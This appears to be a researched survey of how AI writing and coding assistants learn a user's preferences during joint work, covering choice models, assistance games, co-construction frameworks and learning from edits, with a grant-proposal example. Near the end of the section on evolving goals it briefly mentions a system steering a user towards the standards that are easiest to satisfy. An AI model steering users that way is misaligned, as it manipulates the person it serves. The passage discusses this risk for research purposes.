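# Learning what a user wants while building something together: preference elicitation in joint human-AI work

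## What the system has to learn, and from what

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants, either by asking or by interpreting what they do. Economists and builders of recommender systems have long used it with people choosing among finished things, such as cars or films. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, the same problem arises for things that do not exist yet. A person makes a rough request, the system produces a draft, the person changes it or objects to it, and the system has to use those reactions to work out what to do next. The artifact is the document, program or design that they build and revise together.

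An ecologist might work with an AI system on a four-page grant proposal, asking a foundation to fund two years of research on wild bees in farm hedgerows. They write it over ten rounds. In each round, the system writes a draft or revises a passage, and she edits the text, comments on it, picks between versions or moves on. Her opening request is one sentence that names the topic, the foundation and the deadline.

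She knows some of what that sentence leaves out. The foundation caps the budget at €120,000, and her field site floods every winter, so sampling cannot start before April. A system can sometimes fill such gaps by guessing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 and early 2025 prompts that omitted some of 60 plausible requirements for tasks such as travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did much better on format (70.7%), such as putting a summary first, than on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy dropped by as much as 19% as more requirements were added to the prompts. The prompts were of the kind that developers write for applications,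 and newer models probably guess more. But a model cannot learn from training when her particular field site dries out.

She has other preferences that she would recognise but could not put into words. She rejects the opening paragraph in round two as "not me", then accepts a new one at once in round three but cannot say what changed. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool for this situation. The tool samples several completions of a prompt, finds the main ways in which their style varies, and offers each as a slider. The 16 writers who tried it valued these controls, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

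Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a judgement can be put into words. They trained one model directly on texts and people's verdicts on them, and another on scores from written criteria and automatic checks, then compared how well each predicted the verdicts. Criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in creative writing, humour and peer review, the field closest to a grant proposal. These figures describe judgements shared across a whole field. The study treats one person's taste as noise, so the ecologist's preferences may be easier or harder to put into words than those of her discipline. Even where she can name what matters, she may be unable to say how much it matters. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation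 with Language Models* (2024) reports that people find it much harder to give features weights than to rank them.

Some goals have not yet formed when the work begins. In round six the system adds a paragraph on how farmers could use the findings, and after reading it the ecologist decides that advice for farmers should be one of the project's aims. Asking her in round one could not have revealed this aim, because she did not have it yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of AI agents on shopping and travel tasks, includes such "triggered" preferences. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates wants them after the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The test only imitates the process, since the simulated shopper's script includes the preference from the start, with an instruction to hold it back. The sequence also occurs in real collaboration. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*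 (2026) lists a pattern in which the user inspects a delivered draft, notices that something is missing and states a new requirement.

### Utility, constraints and edit cost

A utility function scores each version of the artifact by the user's standards. *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) treats joint work as a search through possible artifacts and writes the function as U_t(x), where x is a version and t is the time, because the standards can change between rounds. Neither the user nor the system can observe the function directly. The system estimates it from the user's reactions, looks for a version that scores well on the estimate, and improves the estimate as it goes. The score may combine several criteria, which for the proposal might include clarity, scientific ambition, feasibility and closeness to the ecologist's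 own voice.

Hard constraints are the conditions a version must meet to be valid. A program has to compile, and the proposal has to fit on four pages and stay under €120,000, though a proposal can do both and still be bad. Soft constraints, such as a preference for a shorter methods section or fewer adjectives, affect how desirable a valid version is. The line between hard and soft is not always sharp. Dutta and colleagues allow a program that does not run to keep some utility if the expert can easily repair it, and a proposal that overruns by two lines can likewise keep some value because it is easy to trim. Some wishes are impossible to grant. If the ecologist wants three field seasons from a two-year grant, the system has to notice the conflict and find out which fallback she would accept.

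A latent preference is one that shapes the user's behaviour but that the system cannot observe directly. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why preferences are hard to observe. They vary with context (an informal tone for family, a formal one for colleagues), they change over time, they can depend on facts that the system lacks, and users may be unaware of them or fail to mention them. A preference can therefore be latent even when the user is fully aware of it. For example, the ecologist has known about the flooded field for years, but it is latent until she mentions it.

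When a user rewrites a sentence the system wrote, the difference between the two versions is edit feedback. Gao and colleagues measure the size of that difference as edit cost, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the system writes "We will sample sixty hedgerows across two counties" and the user changes this to "We will sample forty hedgerows across one county". Counted in words, the edit cost is three. Deleting a 90-word paragraph of padding on the history of beekeeping has an edit cost of 90. The smaller edit matters more because it changes the design of the study, so edit cost is not a measure of importance.

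### One choice between two drafts

Instead of editing, the ecologist can say which of two versions is better. This is a pairwise choice, and the usual mathematical account of it is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. The probability that a person prefers x to y is the logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(x) − U(y)))

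If draft A has utility 2 and draft B has utility 1, the difference is 1 and the ecologist picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. The probability is 50% if the drafts have equal utility, and about 95% if A's utility is higher by 3. According to Stanford's lecture slides *Choice Model P1*, only differences in utility matter in such models, and the scale of utility is arbitrary. Adding ten to both utilities therefore doesn't change the probability.

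The problem arises when A and B are whole proposals. Suppose that in round three the system offers two proposals that differ in four ways, and the ecologist picks A. Below are two invented sets of standards she might hold, with the amount each feature of A adds to its lead over B.

| What A does differently from B | Standards 1 | Standards 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the decline of bees | +1.0 | −0.5 |
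| Puts methods before background | 0 | +2.0 |
| Names a partner farm | 0 | +0.5 |
| Asks for less money | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total difference in utility | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Both sets predict that she picks A 73% of the time, so even if she repeated the same choice a hundred times, the system would learn only the total. Under the second set the opening is a fault, and a system that attributes her choice to the opening will repeat that fault in every later draft.

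A single comparison reveals little about what a user wants. According to the Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, when utility is a weighted sum of features, the information from one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option, and it concerns only the direction in which the two options differ. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when both options are equally likely to be chosen, and falls to about 0.20 when p is 73% and 0.05 when p is 95%. Because each comparison covers only one direction, separating four weights takes at least four comparisons whose differences are independent of one another, and in practice many more, because people choose inconsistently. A four-page proposal has far more than four features, so it would require even more comparisons.

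An example from Dutta and colleagues shows how easily a system can infer too much from a choice. A user who wants a simulation of a double pendulum prefers a specification with seven modules to one with five, and the system records a rule that the user likes detailed modular designs. The rule may be right, but the longer specification also includes a module for analysis and reporting that the shorter one lacks, and the user may have chosen it for that reason. The user then deletes two of the seven modules and adds one for error handling. These edits give evidence about particular modules that the choice alone could not.

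People also find such choices hard to make. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* that one long answer is rarely better than another in every respect. Their annotators agreed moderately when comparing such answers, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, flagging an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. Comparing a pair took 419 seconds, and doing all the marking as well took 455, or 9% longer. Most of the time evidently went into reading and thinking, and a bare choice discards most of the result, including the strength of the preference and the reasons for it. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists both omissions.

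### Other channels of feedback

In ten rounds the ecologist gives the system many signals besides choices:

- Direct edits: she changes "sixty hedgerows" to "forty hedgerows".
- Written comments: she writes "reads like a press release" beside the summary.
- Answers to questions: the system asks whether the foundation pays for equipment, and she replies that it does, up to €10,000.
- Partial acceptance: she keeps the first two sentences of a suggested paragraph and deletes the rest.
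- Undoing: she restores the timeline from round four after the system rewrites it in round five.
- Silence: she leaves the passage on data storage untouched for six rounds.

Surveys of the field divide such signals into explicit preferences, which the user states, and implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes explicit signals as informative but sparse. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that current models followed directly stated preferences more reliably than those users only implied through their style or remarks about past experiences. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats unchanged text as an "empty edit" with a cost of zero, whether the ecologist approved the passage or never read it.

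### Learning during the work and training beforehand

Human preferences shape the model before the ecologist opens it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Dutta and colleagues call this static adaptation, because the result is a single model of human preferences that does not adjust to the current user. It can also hide differences among the annotators. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is not given to the reward model, such as who gave them. If half the annotators like bold claims and half dislike them, a reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups may reward a tone that suits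 neither.

A system that learns during the work has perhaps a few dozen reactions instead of many thousands, but they all come from one person and concern this proposal. Collecting them takes no extra effort, as Gao and colleagues stress, because users edit drafts for their own purposes anyway. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and stores what it has inferred as a short description in words, which the user can read and correct. The two kinds of learning complement each other. Training on many people's ratings gives the ecologist a system that can write a competent proposal, and the system has to learn about the budget cap, the tone and the farmers from the ten rounds.

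### Four outcomes

Whether adaptation has worked depends on which outcome one measures. Artifact quality is how good the proposal is by outside standards, such as scores from expert reviewers who do not know how she wrote it. Fidelity to the user's goal is how closely the proposal describes the project she wants to carry out. Effort covers her time, edits and mental strain, and satisfaction is how content she says she is with the text and the process.

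A proposal can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. Reviewers may admire the quality of a proposal for a survey that she never meant to run. A proposal can also be entirely faithful to her plan and still be poor, because the plan samples too few hedgerows to detect any effect. The amount she edits falls when the drafts improve, but it falls just as fast if she is tired by round nine and lets things pass. Studies therefore need to record the outcomes separately, and some do. In the experiment by Mallavarapu and Gu, the sliders reduced mental demand, effort and frustration, while perceived success stayed about the same as with ordinary prompting. Perceived success is the writers' own judgment, so it belongs with satisfaction rather than quality. In the user study of *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), many participants first chose between two plans for solving a problem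 and then carried one out, so the researchers could compare preference with accuracy and time.

Dutta and colleagues propose a similar list for joint work, without satisfaction: quality of the solution, adherence to the expert's preferences, consistency across levels of detail and kinds of feedback, and complexity, which includes the mental load on the expert. Fidelity is probably the hardest of the four outcomes to measure, because the goal may change during the work. An assessor who compared the finished proposal with the ecologist's opening sentence would mark the advice for farmers as a departure from her request, even though she would call it the best idea in the document.

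## Formal models of building together under an unknown goal

To decide whether the advice for farmers departed from the ecologist's goal, an assessor needs to know what that goal was and when she came to have it. Two formal models of joint work treat the goal differently. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one goal, which exists from the start but which only the person knows. In human–AI co-construction, they form part of the goal while they build the artifact, so nobody knows all of it at the start.

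### The assistance game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by a handful of parts. For the grant proposal they would be:

- The state s is the situation both parties can see, such as the current draft and the comments on it.
- The human's actions a^H include editing, commenting and answering, and the assistant's actions a^R include writing, revising and asking.
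- The reward parameters θ encode the goal, and only the human knows them.
- The shared reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) measures how much a pair of actions advances that goal.
- A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a starting distribution p(s₁, θ) gives the probability of each combination of first state and goal.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy π_H depends on the state and on θ. The assistant cannot see θ, so its policy π_R depends on the history of states and actions instead. Both parties want to make the same quantity as large as possible:

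J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

E is the expected value, the sum runs over the rounds, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward in round ten counts 39% as much as the same reward in round one.

The parameters θ can be anything that specifies the goal. For a coding task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a set of tests that the program should pass. In their experiments, which use the building game Minecraft, θ is the complete plan of a house. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one. The ecologist's θ would be much harder to write down, because it would have to cover the budget cap, the flooded field, her tone of voice, and how much clarity she would give up for ambition.

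The assistant holds a belief b(θ), which is a probability for each possible goal. Whenever the human acts, the assistant updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a^H | s, θ)

The sign ∝ means that the assistant rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the assistant gives a 70% chance that the ecologist wants the proposal to lead with its methods and a 30% chance that she wants it to lead with the decline of bees. She then moves the sampling plan to the first page, which she would do with probability 0.57 if she wanted methods first and 0.07 if she wanted the bees first. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching probability of the move gives 0.399 and 0.021, which add up to 0.420. The probability that she wants methods first therefore rises to 0.399 / 0.420, or 95%.

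That result depends on the two likelihoods, which come from the system's model of how she edits. If she moved the sampling plan because the foundation's template requires it on page one, she would have done so under either goal, and the belief should have stayed at 70%.

### From hidden goals to a game

The model comes from two papers. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described a "hidden-goal Markov decision process", in which an assistant watches a person act, infers the goal and chooses helpful actions. A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An earlier conference paper by Fern and colleagues had already treated the person's goals as a hidden state, with applications from organising office tasks to helping people with dementia. In both, the assistant aims to lower the total cost of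 reaching the goal.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a player too. The person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person observes its "static reward parameters". The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so neither teaching nor learning has to be added as a separate objective.

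If the human's policy is fixed, the two-player game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone, which is easier to analyse. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Shah and colleagues. The person then behaves like part of the environment, because she acts with known probabilities given the draft s and her goal θ. The full state is the pair (s, θ), but the assistant sees only s and must infer θ from her actions. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the current draft and the assistant's current belief about θ hold all the history it needs for planning. The assistant's best policy is called a best response to the person's policy.

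Real users change their policy as they adapt to the system. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) builds on the idea that a person who knows the assistant is learning will choose informative actions. The ecologist might rewrite one paragraph far more thoroughly than it needs, to show the system what she wants everywhere else. A system that treats her edits as lessons can learn faster, but it can also infer lessons she didn't intend. For example, if she fixes a typo in the second paragraph, it may infer that she read the first and approved of it.

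*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with shared payoffs, a person who is teaching does better with an assistant that takes her actions at face value than a person who is not teaching does with an assistant that assumes she is. Failing to notice teaching therefore does less harm than wrongly assuming it. This gives a writing assistant some reason not to read much into what the user left unchanged.

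### When to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF rewards single responses that annotators rate highly, which discourages both clarifying questions and hedged answers. In an assistance game, by contrast, one can calculate the value of asking a question.

Suppose the system is about to write a full draft of the proposal, and that rebuilding it around the other opening would take ten steps, where a step is one turn of work. A question takes one step, and the ecologist's answer settles the matter. If the chance of guessing wrong is 30%, drafting at once costs an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 steps of rework, so asking saves two steps on average. Once she has moved the sampling plan, the chance of guessing wrong is 5%. The expected rework is then half a step, and the question costs more than it saves. In general, asking pays when

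p × L > c

where p is the chance of a wrong guess, L is the cost of redoing the work and c is the cost of the question. With L at ten steps and c at one, the threshold is 10%.

| Chance of a wrong guess | Steps to redo | Expected rework | Better move if a question costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3.0 | Ask |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | Draft |
| 5% | 40 | 2.0 | Ask |
| 30% | 2 | 0.6 | Draft |

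The number of field seasons belongs in the third row. The system may be fairly sure of it, but the budget, timeline and methods all depend on it, so a mistake would require a lot of rework. The wording of one sentence belongs in the fourth row, since the ecologist can change it about as fast as she can answer a question about it.

Her answers may leave some doubt. If a chance r of guessing wrong remains after the question, the condition becomes (p − r) × L > c. She could not explain what was wrong with the opening she rejected as "not me", so a question about style might lower the chance of error only from 30% to 25%. That question would take one step and save only half a step. Showing her two short sample openings might take two steps but lower the chance to 5%, which would save two and a half steps. In that case, a system should show her the samples.

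The calculation also assumes that she notices a wrong guess and has it redone. If she is tired in round nine and lets a poor opening stand, there is no rework, but the proposal is worse. A system that counted only rework would treat that guess as harmless and would ask too few questions. In an assistance game the loss still counts, because the reward depends on θ and not on whether she complains. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this also removes the incentive to deceive the user. It does so within the model, but a deployed system never observes the true reward, so it has to estimate even this loss from her behaviour.

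### Acting without a full solution

Nobody can compute the best policy exactly for a real document. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best action in their model is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists do not expect to find a fast general method for them. Most early studies used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues report an approximate method that handles more than 10^400 possible houses, but each house in their game is a fixed grid of blocks with a known scoring rule.

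QMDP, a common shortcut, plans as if all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends QMDP to two players and identifies conditions under which it is exact. If the person and the robot can each work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, the person's first action reveals the goal. But an edit to a proposal rarely points to a single goal. QMDP can also discourage questions, because asking now seems unnecessary if the next round will reveal the goal anyway.

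A system can also choose actions that do little harm if its guess about the goal is wrong. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of doing this in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One assistant took the action that was best on average across all the goals it thought possible, weighted by how likely each one was. The other picked a goal at random, in proportion to how likely it thought each one was, and acted as if it were correct. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, the averaging assistant was safer because it kept both reachable. But it failed in the one puzzle where its inferences about the goal were inaccurate, while the randomising assistant sometimes helped.

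The case for keeping options open is stronger when the user is not there to answer. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistant whose user does nothing for a while and then reveals the entire reward function in a single turn. Before that turn, the assistant does best by balancing expected reward against its ability to serve a range of possible goals later. For the ecologist, the system might write an opening that works in either order, which adds two steps. Guessing at 30% adds three steps and asking adds one, so the flexible opening makes sense mainly when she has gone home for the day.

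The assistant carries out the work itself in all these methods. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), it only gives advice, which the person is free to ignore. The assistant is then uncertain about her biases as well as her goal. If the ecologist rejects a suggestion to cut her literature review, she may want a long review, or she may dislike deleting her own sentences. An assistant that considers only the first explanation will misjudge her goal if the second is true.

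### Co-construction as search

Dutta and colleagues published the final version of their framework in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2025 under the name HAI-Co2 (Human–AI Co-Construction). The framework describes a search through a construction space X, which contains every candidate version of the artifact, including unfinished ones. Each step of the search moves from one version to a neighbouring one.

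The space has levels of abstraction X₀, X₁, ..., X_J, each more detailed than the last. For the proposal, X₀ might contain lists of aims, X₁ outlines and X₂ full texts. A function f_j maps each version to its more abstract counterpart, so every full text has one outline, which many other texts can share. The person and the system can move between levels as they work. The ecologist could reject a third field season while it is still a line in an outline, before the system has written two pages that depend on it.

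Behind the utility U_t(x) is a list of scores, one for each criterion:

u_t(x) = (u_t^1(x), …, u_t^K(x))

One rule turns the list into a single number. Another rule calculates an outline's value from the values of the texts it could lead to. Suppose outline A could lead to three texts with utilities 2, 5 and 8, and outline B to three with utilities 5, 6 and 7. B is better if the rule takes the average (6 against 5), but A is better if it takes the best case (8 against 7). The best case suits a user who will keep revising until the text is right, and the average suits one who will send the first version. Dutta and colleagues leave the choice of rule open.

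The system chooses its actions based on an informational state, which is its record of the user's preferences, the context and the versions so far. A protocol sets out which questions each party may ask and which responses count as feedback. Under this protocol, the system may ask for advice, and the user may criticise a version, edit it, or say which of two versions is better. An edit from x to x′ is evidence about the difference U_t(x′) − U_t(x). Dutta and colleagues want the system to explore widely early on, while the user's wishes are still vague, and later to avoid abrupt changes and build on what it has learned.

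The framework does not define a best policy or assign a value to the user's time, so it has no direct equivalent of the rule for when to ask. A developer who wanted the system to time its questions well would have to add that calculation.

### The double pendulum, step by step

Dutta and colleagues' running example is a simulation of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another). The three levels in this example are a plain-language specification, a UML diagram (a standard drawing of a program's parts and how they connect) and the Python code. The system uses separately prompted copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model.

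1. The user asks for software in Python that simulates the pendulum, and leaves most other details open.
2. The system writes two specifications. The user picks the longer one and edits its list of modules.
3. A "preference decoder" turns these actions into five written rules: use Python, prefer a detailed modular design, leave out the utilities module, leave out the configuration module, and include error handling.
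4. The system writes two new specifications that take account of the rules, and the user chooses one with six modules.
5. The system draws four UML diagrams from that specification.
6. A language model compares the diagrams in pairs against the specification and the rules, in a knockout that ends with two finalists. The user does not have to judge any of them.
7. The system writes one Python program from each finalist. The user runs both, says which is better, and can add comments or new requirements.
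8. The system uses this feedback, along with a summary of the knockout, in the next round of revision.

The sixth step saves the user the most effort, but if the rule about detailed modular design is based on a misreading of the user's choice, the knockout may eliminate the diagram the user would have preferred without the user noticing. The user then sees two programs that share the same fault.

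The example less clearly illustrates a goal that two parties form together. All five rules record something the user said or did, and none came from the system's arguments or proposals about what the program should be for. The user may have wanted error handling all along and remembered it only when they saw a list without it. An assistance game could describe the whole session by including error handling in θ from the start.

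Dutta and colleagues at first distinguished their framework less sharply from assistance games. In their first preprint, from August 2024, they wrote that it could be seen as a "search-based approach to assistance games". Its utility function had no time index, although they already noted that preferences evolve. In the published version, they added the index and treated the changing objective as a fundamental difference from assistance games.

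Their claims about evidence also changed. The preprint's abstract promised a case study that would "demonstrate its efficacy", but that study consisted of the researchers' own observations, without human raters. The published abstract claims only first steps towards a formalization. The final paper adds a small comparison in which 14 doctoral students read prepared sessions with HAI-Co2 and with plain GPT-4 Turbo. Twelve thought HAI-Co2 suited software development better, and 11 thought it adapted better when the user's preferences changed. However, the students were judging how well a system had served somebody else on a single programming problem, and they used a form that highlighted one assistant's intermediate steps. In the appendix, the researchers disclaim scientific rigour and list parts of the framework they did not build, including the extraction of preferences from real participants.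 The comparison therefore cannot show that co-construction produces better programs.

The failures that motivated the framework also came from GPT-4 Turbo, which left programs incomplete despite explicit instructions and broke one feature while fixing another. These failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the argument from incomplete goals does not depend on them. Even a model that wrote flawless code would have to find out which program the user wanted, and the user might not have decided.

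### Whether the goal exists before the work

Dutta and colleagues take the idea of a goal that forms during the work from multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research that helps people choose when several criteria conflict. Hüllermeier, one of the paper's senior authors, and Slowinski describe this approach as assuming that the preferences of the decision maker (DM) "do not pre-exist in the DM's mind". For example, an analyst might be helping a town council choose a site for a school. The council has never considered how many minutes of travel it would accept in exchange for a larger playground. When the analyst asks, the council has to work out an answer, and in doing so it forms a preference.

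This directly challenges the assistance game, which draws the whole goal, including advice for farmers, from the starting distribution p(s₁, θ) before anyone has acted. Dutta and colleagues take a milder position than the quotation, holding that the user's objective is partly determined at the start and develops from there.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the ecologist's deeper goal, research that would help wild bees, never changed. She learned from the paragraph in round six that advising farmers was a way to achieve it. On this view, θ stays fixed while her beliefs about the means change. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a roughly similar model. The AI system is uncertain about both the fixed parameters that govern how the person thinks and a cognitive state that the person updates after each new observation and each piece of assistance.

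A formal model can also let the goal change. In *NOPA* (2023), a model for assistants in the home, the person's goal g is part of the hidden state and has its own transition rule, p(g′ | s, g, a, s′), where a is the helper's action. The static goal in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition is therefore a modelling choice that others can drop. HAI-Co2 also lets utility vary with time but, unlike NOPA, has no rule for how U_t becomes U_(t+1).

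Both replies have drawbacks. NOPA still draws every goal from a set the designer fixes in advance, and a system cannot assign a probability to advice for farmers if the set leaves it out. The designer could include every aim anyone might state, but the system would then need sensible starting probabilities for all of them. The appeal to a deeper goal can also become empty. If θ may be as general as "whatever she would endorse after enough thought", it fits any course the work could take and gives the system very little guidance on what to write next.

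The two accounts do make different predictions in one kind of case. Suppose the proposal has room for either advice to farmers or visits to schools, and the ecologist will eventually read a paragraph on each. If her deeper goal is fixed and she learns only facts from the paragraphs, she should make the same choice whichever she reads first. If the work itself forms her goal, she may settle on the first idea she reads and be as content with it as she would have been with the other. An effect of reading order would not be conclusive, because people with fixed goals can also give too much weight to what they read first. But if the order made no difference, the case for a fixed goal would be stronger.

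The disagreement also affects what the system should maximise. Suppose version A of the proposal lacks the advice for farmers and version B includes it. By the ecologist's standards in round five, A is worth 6 and B is worth 5. By her standards in round seven, A is still worth 6 but B is worth 8. Someone who thinks her goal was fixed can say that she was mistaken in round five and that B was better all along. Someone who thinks the work formed her goal has to decide instead whether her earlier or later judgement counts. A system that maximised U_5 would never have shown her the advice. One that maximised her later utility would have shown it to her, but could also have raised that utility by steering her towards whatever standards were easiest to satisfy, a risk that Dutta and colleagues acknowledge and propose to monitor.

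## What edits and other feedback reveal in theory

A system has to infer the ecologist's standards from what she does, whether it serves her earlier standards or her later ones. She rarely just picks one of two drafts. She rewrites sentences, writes comments and sometimes stops the system halfway through a revision. Much of the theory for interpreting these signals comes from work on robots and search engines that predates language models able to draft a usable proposal.

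### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice, even when nobody has offered the person any options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that she thought stopping was better. To interpret a signal this way, a system needs a set C of things the person could have done. It also needs a rule ψ that matches each of them with an outcome, which for the ecologist is a draft. The probability that she does c is then

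P(c) = exp(β · U(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · U(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0 she picks at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the best. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It supplies the likelihoods that an assistance game needs for Bayes' rule.

| What the ecologist does | What she could have done | The drafts the system compares |
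|---|---|---|
| Edit: rewrites the opening paragraph | Keep the system's paragraph | The draft with her paragraph and the draft with the system's |
| Correction: changes "sixty hedgerows" to "forty" in the summary | Put any other number there | Complete plans, each with one number carried through to the budget and timeline |
| Instruction: writes "shorten the methods" | Write a different instruction | All the drafts that fit each instruction |
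| Stop: interrupts a rewrite of the timeline | Let the system finish | The half-rewritten timeline and the finished one |

An edit works like a choice between two options, one of which the user wrote herself. A correction has consequences beyond the part corrected. When a person pushes a robot's arm at one point of its path, the system looks for the smooth path closest to the original that passes through the new point and treats the push as a choice of that whole path. A writing system would likewise have to work out what forty hedgerows mean for the rest of the proposal.

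Stopping the system reveals the least detail about what a user wants. It implies only that she prefers the half-rewritten timeline to the one the system was about to finish. That can be strong evidence against the finished version, because a half-rewritten timeline is worth very little, but it is no evidence if she stopped because her train was leaving.

### When the system assumes the wrong options

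The system sees what the ecologist did but has to guess what else she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

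The same thing can happen with a deletion. Suppose the system includes a calculation of how many hedgerows the study needs to detect an effect, and the ecologist sees that it is wrong. She cannot redo it that evening, so she deletes it. There are two explanations:

- She wants a sound calculation in the proposal. A corrected one would be worth 3 to her, no calculation 1 and the wrong one 0.
- She thinks the proposal needs no calculation. Leaving it out is worth 1, and either version of it is worth 0.

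She could only keep the calculation or delete it, and with a β of 1 she deletes it with probability 73% under both explanations, so the deletion provides no evidence about which is true. But if the system wrongly assumes that she could also have corrected it, it calculates the probability of deletion as 11% under the first explanation and 58% under the second. Starting from even odds, it becomes 83% confident that she wants no calculation, and it may omit calculations from every later draft.

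Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from such errors with simulated people and robots in small grid worlds, comparing how well the robot did with right and wrong assumptions about the person's options. The median loss was zero for every type of error, but the averages differed. When the robot assumed all the person's real options plus a better one that the person lacked, as in the deletion example, the average loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the person also had options that the robot had left out. In the worst cases, the person picked the less bad of two poor paths, but the robot assumed that much better ones had been available, so it inferred that the person wanted what they were trying to avoid.

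They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which helped on average when the person's best option was really available to her. This would not have helped the ecologist, because the system had already assumed too many. They also suggest checking the assumed options with the person, which would have worked here because the system could have asked whether she wanted the calculation removed or fixed.

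### Learning from slightly better versions

Coactive learning uses the user's improvements to the system's output, without modelling everything the user might have done. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, designed it for systems such as search engines and translation programs. In each round t, the system receives a context x_t and presents its best attempt y_t, and the user returns a version ȳ_t that is better but usually not the best possible. The system never learns how much better ȳ_t is.

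The method assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, U(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y), where φ lists the features of a version and w* holds the user's true weights. The system starts with all its weights at zero and updates them after each round:

w_(t+1) = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

An edit raises the weight on features the user added and lowers the weight on features she removed. For example, if the ecologist's version has one more citation and two fewer adjectives, the weight on citations rises by 1 and the weight on adjectives falls by 2.

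How fast this works depends on how much she improves each draft. Suppose every edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap in utility between the system's draft and the best possible one. When an edit falls short of that, a term ξ_t records the shortfall. The average gap over T rounds, called the average regret, then satisfies

average regret ≤ (1 / αT) · Σ ξ_t + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the greatest possible length of the feature vector and ‖w*‖ is the length of the vector of true weights.

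The proof first bounds the length of the learned weights. The system always presents the draft that scores highest on its current weights, so no update has a positive component along them, and their length stays at most 2R√T. The inner product of the learned and true weights equals the sum of all her improvements in utility. It cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so her improvements add up to at most 2R√T · ‖w*‖. Each improvement closes at least a fraction α of the gap, apart from any shortfall, so this also limits the total gap.

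The bound is weak for a single proposal. If R‖w*‖ is 1, the gap is at most 2. With an α of 0.5 and no shortfalls, the bound is 1.26 after ten rounds and takes 1,600 rounds to reach 0.1. If her edits close only a tenth of the gap, the bound doesn't drop below 2, and so isn't useful, until after round 100. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can do better in general. In their worst case, each round raises a new issue. A real user may be much easier to learn from, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

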